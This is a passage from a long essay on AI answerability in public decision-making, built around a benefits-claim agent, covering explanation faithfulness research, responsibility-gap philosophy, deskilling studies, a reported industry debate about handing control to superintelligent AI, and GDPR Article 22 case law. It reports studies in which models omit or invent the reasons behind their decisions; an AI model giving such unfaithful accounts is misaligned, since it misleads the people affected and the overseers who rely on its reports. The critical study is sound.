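The agent's replies to the first two letters are worth having only if the reasons in them produced the decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects what influenced the output. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not.

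In one common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to one answer. When the hint changes the model's choice, they check whether its written reasoning acknowledges this. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test 41,832 times on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. When the hint was that the user favoured a certain answer, the overall rate was 53.9%.

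Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only about 28.6% of their final answers. The lower figure matters more to the claimant, who receives the letter but not the notes. All these rates are rough, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions that are closer to benefit claims than quiz questions are. It gave seven models from 2025 or earlier job, loan and university applications to decide. Software produced pairs of applications that were meant to differ in one respect, such as the applicant's gender, and looked for differences that changed the decision but did not appear among the model's stated reasons. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4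 rejected one applicant, giving his debts relative to his income as the reason. It approved the other, whose finances were identical, on the stated ground that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts.

The hidden effects were mostly small, about 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and the gender and race effects favoured women and minority applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that some may come from accidental differences between the paired applications. But the rejected borrower's case shows why answering to someone requires giving the actual reasons for a decision. He was told something true about his finances that did not explain his rejection, and he could pay off some debt and reapply because of it.

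A different method gives more encouraging results. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked other models to make such predictions for 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, with and without the explanation, and calculated:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

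If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

That is evidence against the claim in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that language models have no access to the processes behind their outputs. The models seem to have some access, or at least their explanations contain information that an outsider would not have. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors.

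*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found that when models had to explain an unfavourable prediction that nothing in the prompt seemed to support, some invented a reason. This failure would worry a claimant more. The two most expensive models were the most faithful, so the problem may shrink. A city can also reduce it by designing the task so that the model needs written reasoning to complete it. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), such reasoning tends to be faithful, although models sometimes keep writing long after reaching an answer.

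The claimant should therefore treat the agent's stated reasons as useful but inconclusive evidence about the decision. She should probably treat an officer's reasons the same way, since people also misreport why they acted. Better engineering could make the agent's stated reasons accurate without making the agent answerable for the decision. A thermostat's display may show exactly why the heating came on, but nobody thinks the thermostat is answerable for the temperature.

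### Tasioulas on judges

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposes that an AI could in principle replace a judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers as well as human judges' opinions do. Because he thinks what matters "is the result, not the process", the AI would have to give reasons that support its decision, but they need not be the reasons that produced it.

Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, answers him on the ground most favourable to machines. He sets aside mercy and democracy and considers only a "thin" idea of the rule of law, on which rules must be public, clear and stable, and officials must apply them as announced. Machines might be expected to do well here because they do not get tired or take bribes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

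1. The rule of law matters mainly because it respects people's ability to weigh reasons and act on them.
2. An official fully respects that ability only by deciding because of the law, explaining the decision in those terms and answering for it as one reasoner to another.
3. An AI system may reach the decision the law requires, but it cannot commit itself to the law or to the decision.
4. So something of value is lost when an AI replaces a judge, even if its decisions are legally correct.

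Much of the support for the second premise comes from the purposes of explanations. A litigant who learns the judge's reasons can check them, challenge them and see that someone considered her arguments. She also learns that the decision matched the law because the judge followed the law, and not by luck. Tasioulas mentions an image classifier that usually told wolves from huskies correctly, but did so by detecting snow in the picture rather than any feature of the animals. He calls a justification a kind of fool's gold if it played no part in producing the decision.

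He accepts that some systems could avoid this problem, such as older programs that follow rules written in ordinary language. They still would not be answerable in his sense, because a program cannot step back from the law and decide whether to commit itself to it. He thinks being judged by someone who can do this has value in itself. A litigant who loses and thinks the ruling is wrong may still appreciate that the judge took responsibility for it.

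In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Justice Kristina Stern, an Australian appeal judge, raises juries as an awkward case for Tasioulas. She observes that juries give no reasons and nobody can test whether they followed the judge's directions, yet the public accepts them. She suggests that the problem with automated decisions may be less the lack of explanations than the lack of the human and moral framework that people associate with justice.

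Stern's example shows that a decision can be legitimate even if nobody explains it to the person concerned. It is a weaker objection to the idea of moral address, because jurors can understand a defendant's plea and let it change their minds, even though they never reply. A silent listener who understands might be better than one who replies at length without understanding.

Tasioulas also considers the objection that he compares machines with ideal judges, when real judges often rationalise their decisions after the fact. He replies that with human judges, real answerability is at least possible, which gives us something to hope for. That seems right for a court that sometimes lives up to the ideal, but it offers little comfort to someone whose benefits office has sent form letters for thirty years. Tasioulas does not claim to have shown that AI should never judge, and he thinks the losses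 and gains need weighing case by case.

### Liability without answerability

Debates about responsibility for machines usually start from the responsibility gap. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias traced this gap to machines that keep learning after release. Nobody can fully predict or control such a machine, and we normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control.

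Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later argued, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), that the difficulty of finding someone to blame is one of four gaps. The others are in people's ability to explain their conduct to one another, in officials' ability to account for themselves to the public, and in the willingness of those who build and use systems to take responsibility in advance. These distinctions apply to the benefits case, where a compensation fund and a named defendant would not help an official explain a decision she never considered.

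A completely predictable program, with no machine learning, could also create a gap in answerability if nobody at the city had judged that stopping this woman's income in December was justified.

### Can an official answer for the machine?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that technology creates any such gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of technology. Applied to the city, this view suggests that an official could answer on the agent's behalf, as ministers already do for decisions by civil servants they have never met.

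An official who does this might be answering for the system. She can explain why the city bought the agent, how the city tested it, and why an error rate of 3% is better than one of 8%. Tasioulas accepts that these are real human responsibilities, but he thinks they are too distant, because the official owes the same account to everyone the system affects and has not made or taken responsibility for any particular decision.

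Alternatively, the official could adopt the decision as her own. She reads the claimant's file after the third letter arrives, considers whether the city was right, and either defends the decision or reverses it. This seems to give the claimant nearly everything she asked for. But the official needs time to think about the decision and the freedom to reverse it, or she is just a spokesperson. Stern describes Phoenix, an AI platform that prepares draft judgments for Chinese judges to review and sign. A judge can answer for such a draft if she would have refused to sign a bad one. The city may also blame the official for errors she had no real chance to catch.

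If one in ten of the 10,000 claimants complained each year and each complaint took an hour, answering them would need less than one full-time officer. So answerability is a strong reason for the city to employ someone who can take up complaints, but a much weaker reason to have a human decide every case. Those who want a human to decide every case need a further argument, such as Susienka's claim that someone must bear the moral weight of a decision before it takes effect.

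It is less clear that the city could answer the claimant as an institution, with no particular official involved. In *Find the Gap* (2024), Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argue that limited knowledge and control do not set AI apart, because cognitive science finds similar limits in humans. They locate the important gap in vulnerability, since people are exposed to what AI systems do to them but the systems are not exposed to people in return. A city, considered apart from the people who work for it, is no more vulnerable to the claimant's anger than the agent is. It can answer her only through people whom her complaint can reach.

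### What if machines came to understand?

The other main reply is that machines may eventually gain these abilities. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave two reasons to doubt this in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), which is mainly about weapons. They argued that no list of rules can capture moral judgment, so a machine that follows such a list cannot exercise it. They also argued that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons.

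One argument holds that machines can't have moral judgment because moral judgment can't be written down as rules. Language models weaken this argument. Nobody writes down the moral rules that a language model applies, since it learns from enormous numbers of examples, much as critics of rule-following say people do. That doesn't prove such models have moral judgment, but it removes one reason for thinking they could not.

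The argument about reasons does not depend on how engineers build the machine. To support it, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compare the machine to a soldier who obeys the laws of war but is indifferent to the people he kills. Many of us would not want to send him to fight. Some of that reluctance probably comes from a suspicion that he will eventually do something terrible, and the suspicion is hard to suppress even when the example rules that out. The same difficulty affects our intuitions about a faultless benefits agent.

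Tests can show whether a model applies its stated moral reasons consistently. One dataset that Mayne and colleagues used consists of dilemmas about a self-driving car. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, on the stated principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, again killing the men, even though the same principle required continuing straight. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

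People are often inconsistent too, and later models may well pass this test. Passing would show that a system responds reliably to moral reasons, but not that the claimant's situation matters to it. Philosophers disagree about whether mattering to the system involves anything beyond that responsiveness. Anyone who thinks it does should say what evidence would support that view, because otherwise the claim that machines cannot answer to the people they decide about will be impossible to test.

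On Darwall's account, those who are accountable to one another can also make demands of one another. If the agent could really take up the claimant's complaint, it might also have complaints against the city, for example that no one asked whether it was willing to decide 10,000 claims a year.

### Does the judge have to be human?

Several versions of the dignity argument would no longer hold if machines gained the relevant capacities. The worry about unfaithful reasons would disappear if a machine's explanations reliably matched the actual causes of its decisions. Darwall defines authority and accountability without mentioning human beings, so a machine that could recognise and respond to demands would meet his definitions. Tasioulas's argument about answerability would fail for a machine that could commit itself to the law after weighing the reasons for and against doing so.

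Tasioulas's requirement of reciprocity is harder for a machine to meet. He values the relationship in which citizens guide their conduct by the law and officials guide their decisions by the same law. He describes it as a relationship both between human beings and between members of a political community. A machine could reason perfectly and still belong to neither group. He adds that a shared human nature helps us interpret one another, but this part of his argument would weaken if machines came to interpret us well.

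A decision-maker need not belong to the same political community as the person it decides about. Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal has long included judges from Britain and Australia, and litigants could address them as easily as local judges. So the argument has to rest on membership of humanity. If its defenders say this membership matters because humans can suffer or fear poverty, they are again relying on capacities that a machine might one day have.

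Defenders of the dignity argument could instead say that some relationships matter regardless of anyone's abilities. A father who sends a more attentive stranger to his daughter's school play has not done what he owed her. Perhaps citizens similarly owe it to one another to take part in governing themselves, and cannot meet that duty by handing the work to something that governs better. This argument would apply even to a machine that understood everything. But citizens already delegate most decisions to officials without giving up self-government, so the argument may require only that a fellow citizen can be called on to defend or reverse the decision about the claimant, not that a fellow citizen makes it.

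## What do people lose by handing decisions over?

Susienka's second argument is that handing decisions over is bad for the people who delegate, whether or not claimants get the recognition respect they deserve. Suppose the claimant in the benefits case has no complaint, because the agent read the right scans, an official answered her letters, and she accepts the result. The city's officers have still stopped making 10,000 decisions a year.

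### Effective responsibility

Susienka takes her main idea from the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that democracy is a way of life. He thought it required "every mature human being" to help form the values that people live by together, partly because this is how individuals develop fully. Democracies start to break down, in his view, when people feel shut out and lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for what their society does. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

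1. Living with dignity includes making moral decisions and taking responsibility for one's society.
2. People keep the ability to do this, and their confidence in it, only by using it on decisions that matter.
3. If people routinely hand such decisions to machines, they have fewer occasions to use it.
4. So the practice degrades those who delegate, even if every decision is correct.

Here "dignity" means a life fit for a person, not inherent worth. The argument claims that delegation makes such a life harder to lead. This claim is partly about effects, so evidence can count for or against it.

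She also thinks that making decisions keeps people thinking about the rules. A judge who has to sentence someone under a harsh law may come to doubt the law, and an officer who stops sick people's payments every December may ask whether the city should change its policy. The agent could apply the same policy 10,000 times without anyone at the city thinking about it. The city could have the agent report how many claimants fall behind on rent, which might reveal more than any one officer sees, but someone would still have to read the report and care about it.

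The argument is more convincing for officers and judges than for citizens in general. Most citizens never decide a benefit claim, so they lose little direct responsibility when an agent takes over. They would lose more if a machine replaced juries, because jury service is one of the few times ordinary people make a grave decision about someone else.

### Does relying on AI erode skill?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the loss of moral skill through disuse "moral deskilling". In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) cites Vallor when he warns that our moral "muscles" may atrophy if we delegate too readily, until we end up delegating all our choices. Most of the evidence on deskilling, however, concerns technical skill.

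The most discussed study of AI's effect on doctors' skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after their centres began using AI software to spot growths. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after working with AI.

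There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection. Also, the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, as we would expect it to if the doctors had become worse at finding them.

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills it requires. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a randomised study of 52 software developers learning a new programming library. Those who had AI help scored about 50% on a later quiz, while those without it scored 67%. In a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48%, but after losing access to it, the students scored 17% lower in an exam than those who had never had it. Some of that drop may come from lower motivation or the sudden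 change in conditions. If these results carry over to public offices, the city should worry more about new recruits than about experienced staff.

Recruiters are closer to the benefits case because they make decisions about people. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters feared that they could no longer do parts of their work unaided, and one said, "I cannot do my job without ChatGPT." Some also chose tasks for AI without much thought, though deciding when to delegate is a professional skill. Others expected to gain skills, such as creativity. Interviews can show that people feel dependent on AI, but they can't measure how much worse their decisions have become.

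None of these studies measured whether people become worse at moral judgment, for example at noticing that a rule would be cruel in a particular case. Moral judgment probably needs practice, as other skills do. But an officer who spends six minutes on each file may get little practice now, and if the agent took the routine claims, she might have time to think properly about the difficult ones.

### Tragic choices

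Danaher agrees that moral agency is worth maintaining, but he argues that people should sometimes let machines make what he calls tragic choices. In a tragic choice, someone's obligations conflict, and whichever they meet, they still have a duty to whoever loses out. His main example is the doctors who had too few ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, he contrasts tragic choices with conflicts between beliefs. A man who thinks he married on a Friday drops that belief when he learns that the date was a Saturday, but a doctor who gives the last ventilator to one patient still feels that she has failed the other.

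Danaher thinks people often cope by deceiving themselves into thinking no conflict exists, like those who say they care about animals but eat factory-farmed pork. They may instead make the choice openly and live with the guilt, and often with unfair blame from others. They can also pass the choice to someone else, but this usually moves the distress to that person. Social media companies pay moderators to look at traumatic material so that users don't have to.

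Machines, at least at present, feel no distress about their choices. Delegating a decision to one could therefore remove the burden instead of passing it to someone else, provided we do not then look for a human to blame. This is why Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps, which most writers treat as a problem to solve.

One objection is that somebody chose to delegate. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate is separate from the decision that is delegated. Two farmers who cannot agree on how to divide a field may be right to leave it to an arbitrator, but the arbitrator decides where the boundary goes. However, the farmers agreed to arbitration and have to live with the result, while the managers would be imposing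 the machine's choices on patients who never agreed to them. Di Nucci therefore seems right about the hospital.

Susienka would also deny that the distress is simply bad, because she thinks making a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold". This is plausible for a judge passing sentence, but it is hard to believe that a doctor becomes a better moral agent by choosing between dying patients for the hundredth time.

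Danaher's argument about tragic choices covers few decisions like the claimant's, because she fails a medical test and nobody else's claim competes with hers. Choosing which of two disabled tenants gets the city's only adapted flat would be a better example. Danaher also says people should delegate only to reliable systems and keep plenty of opportunities to exercise moral agency, so he and Susienka disagree less about deskilling than it first appears.

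### Rule by algorithm

Danaher was more worried about delegation in an earlier paper, *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where he argued that public decisions are legitimate only if they rest on reasons that citizens can in principle discover and accept. On this view, opaque algorithms fail the test even if they decide well. In his later paper, he is more tolerant of opacity, at least for tragic choices, because spelling out a trade-off can make it harder to bear. The two positions are hard to combine in practice, since a patient denied a ventilator has an especially strong interest in knowing how the machine ranked her.

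The philosopher Zsolt Kapelner considers the extreme case in an essay for *Artificial Intelligence*, a journal issue that Balogh, Szalai and Zvolenszky (2019) edited. He imagines that a collection of algorithms, with no human supervision and no mind or interests of their own, makes every political decision. The defence of this arrangement adapts an argument for rule by experts:

1. Citizens have a right to competent government.
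2. The algorithms would govern much more competently than any group of humans.
3. So there is a strong reason to replace democracy with the algorithms.

Kapelner does not think Danaher's point about opacity defeats this defence. In his view, rulers owe citizens a justification because one person's power over another threatens their equality. When the algorithms decide, nobody is subject to another person's will. Citizens might reasonably suspect that the algorithms decide badly, but they can suspect the same of a democracy.

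Kapelner rejects rule by algorithm because it would make people less free. Suppose a scientist puts a chip in your brain that switches off your deliberation whenever you face a career decision and picks an option at random. The scientist never tells you what to do, but you are less free because your own wishes no longer make a difference. Kapelner thinks citizens ruled by algorithms would be in a similar position, however good the policies were. He thinks automating only part of government could also reduce their freedom. Many people might accept the loss. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans said they would support replacing some legislators with AI. She thinks this support may partly reflect mistrust between people.

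The freedom argument is weaker against delegation that citizens can easily reverse. Many democracies let independent central banks set interest rates, and few voters feel unfree, since parliament can take the power back. The city's agent might likewise be acceptable if the council regularly voted on whether to keep it. However, loss of skill can make delegation irreversible even where the law allows people to reverse it. A council that had not employed a benefits officer for twenty years could vote to remove the agent and find nobody able to take over.

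### The November 2026 dispute

AI companies began debating a version of this question in November 2026. On 25 November, Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), which described views inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Mills's sources said some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more intelligent than people). The reasoning, which resembles the outcome objection, is that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

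An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mills also cited Amodei's past remarks. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, which is close to the idea of a non-delegable decision.

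Executives at rival companies rejected any handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), published in Newsweek, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, had told a Harvard audience in October that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would take control. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

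Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He said AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes and society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He also called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but had a "mixed" view of letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

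Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report, which "speaks for itself", and that it had covered Anthropic's response at length. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found Amodei's denial consistent with his public record and called the Axios framing uncharitable. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that readers could reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover.

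The executives Amodei, Altman and Wang all say that AI should not take over society, so their stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. Mowshowitz argues that no company has a good plan for preventing such a takeover if it builds superintelligent AI. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task also leaves many ordinary cases unclear. For example, the benefits agent completes a task from beginning to end, but that task is a small part of governing.

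### A ban or a limit?

Susienka says the harm to decision-makers is smaller in a one-off case and grows as delegation becomes general practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026) makes a similar point about medical training, where each act of delegation may be reasonable but together they erode the skill. If so, the argument supports limiting how much people delegate overall. It cannot explain why a human must decide any particular claim, as long as officers decide enough other claims.

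Even a limit on delegation would harm some claimants. If officers kept 2,000 of the 10,000 claims for practice, they would make about 160 errors, compared with 60 if the agent decided the same claims. About 100 more people a year would get a wrong decision, and they could fairly ask why the city had used their claims to keep its officers skilled. The officers could instead practise on copies of the files while the agent's decisions stood, much as pilots use simulators. That might preserve their skill, but it would not give them effective responsibility, because nothing would depend on what they decided.

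The argument comes closest to supporting a ban when the decision being handed over is what to delegate. Susienka wants the public to deliberate about which decisions to reserve for humans, and observes that automation threatens the conditions for deliberating well. People who hand the benefits office to an agent can change their minds if they still have the skill and power to take it back. If they also let a machine decide what to delegate, they give up the means of correcting a mistaken delegation.

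## What does data-protection law guarantee?

European legislators began restricting decisions by machines in the 1970s. The rule they developed is now Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions, and lawyers often call it a right to a human decision. The article would apply to the agent in the benefits case, but the city could probably keep using the agent.

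### From the French law to the GDPR

In 1974 Le Monde revealed a French government plan to link the state's files on each citizen through a single identification number. The scandal led to a data law in January 1978. Its first article required computing to serve every citizen and to respect human identity, human rights, privacy and freedom. Its second article restricted decisions that assess a person's conduct. Courts could not base them on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Public authorities and companies could, but not on that processing alone.

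This would probably not have helped the claimant, because whether she can walk 50 metres has little to do with her conduct or personality. The French legislators seem to have feared a machine that sums up what kind of person someone is. They also gave people a right to know and dispute the reasoning behind automated results that an institution used against them, which would have helped her more.

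The EU adopted a similar rule in Article 15 of its 1995 data-protection directive. It covered decisions with legal or other significant effects if they rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate someone's personal qualities, such as reliability or performance at work. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. When the GDPR replaced the directive in 2018, the rule became wider, since the text of Article 22 no longer requires the processing to evaluate anyone. It also became easier to avoid, because legislators added an exception for explicit consent.

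In *The Right to a Human in the Loop* (2017), the legal scholar Meg Leta Jones argues that European law keeps a human involved in the decision to protect the dignity of the person concerned, while American policy promoted full automation as fair and objective.

Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor recital 71, the part of the preamble that explains it, mentions dignity. Recital 71 mentions errors and discrimination instead. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, gave other reasons when it proposed the directive. In 1990 it wanted people to have some part in important decisions about them, so that powerful institutions would not judge them solely by their "data shadow". In 1992 it warned that a computer's result looks so objective that officials may give it too much weight and abandon their own responsibility. This describes automation bias well, but a rule about decisions made without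 meaningful human involvement does little to stop officials from deferring too much to the computer when they do take part.

The 2018 revision of Convention 108, a data-protection treaty of the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation separate from the EU), mentions human dignity in its preamble. The official commentary says that safeguards must prevent people from being treated as mere objects, which resembles the German object formula. But the revised treaty gives people a right not to be subject to a significant automated decision without having their views considered. This is close to Martini and Nink's position that dignity requires a chance to respond, and it allows a machine to make the decision if it takes the person's views into account.

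### Does Article 22 cover the benefits agent?

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

The agent makes a decision when it stops the claimant's payments, and that decision is solely automated because no officer approves it. It would still be solely automated if the city hired someone just to click "approve" on 10,000 letters. The EU's data-protection regulators, in guidelines revised in 2018, required human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.

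The effect is also easy to establish, because the regulators give the denial of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with "similarly significant" effects. Most targeted advertising would not qualify.

Article 22's protection therefore depends on the word "solely". If an officer spent six minutes on the claimant's file and agreed with the agent after real thought, Article 22 would not apply and she would lose its safeguards, though the city might still owe her a hearing or an appeal under other laws. An institution can therefore avoid the rule by adding a fairly modest amount of human attention, even if the machine did nearly all the work.

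### The three exceptions

Article 22 covers the agent, so the city needs an exception. One applies when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person. The claimant has no contract with the city, so the city cannot use this exception, which matters more to banks, insurers and employers.

Another exception applies when the person explicitly consents. Consent must be free, and under recital 43 it is unlikely to be free when the organisation is a public authority with much more power than the person. A city that told claimants to tick a box or lose their income would not obtain valid consent.

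The city's realistic option is the remaining exception, which covers decisions authorised by EU or national law. The authorising law must contain suitable measures to protect people's rights and interests. Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, has a brief, general provision allowing authorities to make decisions automatically. It is debatable whether that provision contains suitable measures, but Article 22 does not prevent a parliament from writing a more careful one.

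The claimant's scans are health data, so the city faces a further restriction. Under Article 22(4), organisations may not base these decisions on health data or other especially sensitive data unless the person explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both exceptions require suitable safeguards. This makes the legislators' task harder, but they could probably invoke the public interest in running a disability-benefit system accurately and cheaply.

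An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent to make a solely automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 of the GDPR leaves the safeguards to the authorising law. Recital 71 mentions human intervention for every case, but a recital only guides interpretation and is not binding by itself. Article 22 therefore guarantees less to a claimant whose benefits the state stops than to a customer whose bank refuses a loan.

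Suppose the authorising law gives the claimant all three safeguards anyway. They would work well for her second letter, in which she pointed out that the agent had read another patient's report. They would do less for the letter about Christmas, because the person who intervenes must be able to reconsider the decision but need not defend it to her or be sorry for it. The safeguards also operate after the decision, and Article 22 does not require the city to keep paying her until a human has looked at the file.

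### When a score counts as the decision

Many organisations act on scores produced by another company's software. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this arrangement in December 2023, in Case C-634/21, usually called SCHUFA after Germany's best-known credit agency. The agency estimates how likely people are to repay their debts by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics and looking at how those others have behaved.

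A lender refused a loan to an applicant, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions themselves. The data-protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to take further action, and OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

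The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It also relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, which meant the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

The court also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask only the lender for an explanation, and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA, which did know, would have no duty to explain it. OQ would then have no effective protection from either company.

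The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. This settled an old argument over whether the "right not to be subject" to a decision protects only people who object. The court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German law on credit scores provided a valid exception, but expressed serious doubts about that law.

Suppose the city brings back its officers but buys a score from a contractor that estimates whether each claimant has recovered. If officers stop payments almost every time the score is above 90%, the contractor has probably made a decision under Article 22, even though an officer signs every letter. The ruling gives no figure for how often officers would have to disagree with the score before the contractor was no longer making the decision. If they departed from it in one case out of five, the contractor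 could reasonably argue that it had not decided anything.

The SCHUFA ruling partly closes the gap left by the word "solely" because it takes into account what recipients of a score usually do with it. But its purpose is to ensure that somebody has to justify the score, and a lender with a valid exception may still rely entirely on the machine.

### What explanation can people demand?

The GDPR separately gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when Article 22 applies. The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025 in Case C-203/22, Dun and Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found CK not creditworthy enough. Dun and Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, cited trade secrets and would not explain it fully. CK won a ruling in Austria that the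 company had to provide more information, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce it, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice.

The court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Handing over an algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, since most people could not understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

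This is much the same test that Arunkumar V applied to language models, and the benefits agent's first letter would fail it because it left out the claimant's savings. Volokh's persuasive machine judge would not meet the requirement either, because the court used the word "actually" and the judge's opinions need not reflect how it reached its decisions.

An organisation cannot avoid the duty just by citing trade secrets. It must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. Under the judgment, a national law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

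The court tied the right to an explanation to the safeguards in Article 22, because people can hardly contest a decision they do not understand. An explanation helps the claimant understand the facts and the rule behind the decision, but it does not guarantee that a human takes responsibility for it, because a machine could write an explanation that meets the court's standard.

### The Digital Omnibus

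In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a rule that an organisation may make a solely automated decision only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. The contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the same decision.

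In *Beyond Simplification*, the civil-society network European Digital Rights (EDRi) objected that the change would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services.

The second fear has more substance than the first. The new word order would change little by itself, because a rule that allows something only in three cases forbids it in all others, though courts might interpret the exceptions more generously. The change to the contract exception would matter a good deal. At present, a customer can argue that a bank did not need to use a machine to decide on her loan, because it could have asked a loan officer. The Commission's wording would remove this argument.

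Governments in the Council of the EU, which must agree the law with the European Parliament, left Article 22 unchanged in their first draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By May they had brought back a rewrite of the article that kept the phrase "right not to be subject". Barczentewicz, who wanted looser rules, regretted in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that this wording preserved the prohibition in principle from SCHUFA, and that the Commission's clarification about contracts had moved to a recital.

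That move may make less difference than either side expects. Recital 38 of the 22 June draft (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026) still explains that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also make it. Judges do not have to follow a recital, but they often use one to interpret an unclear word, and "necessary" is unclear. The recital adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should choose the less intrusive one. This rule covers only the choice between automated methods, so it would not help a customer who wanted a person to decide.

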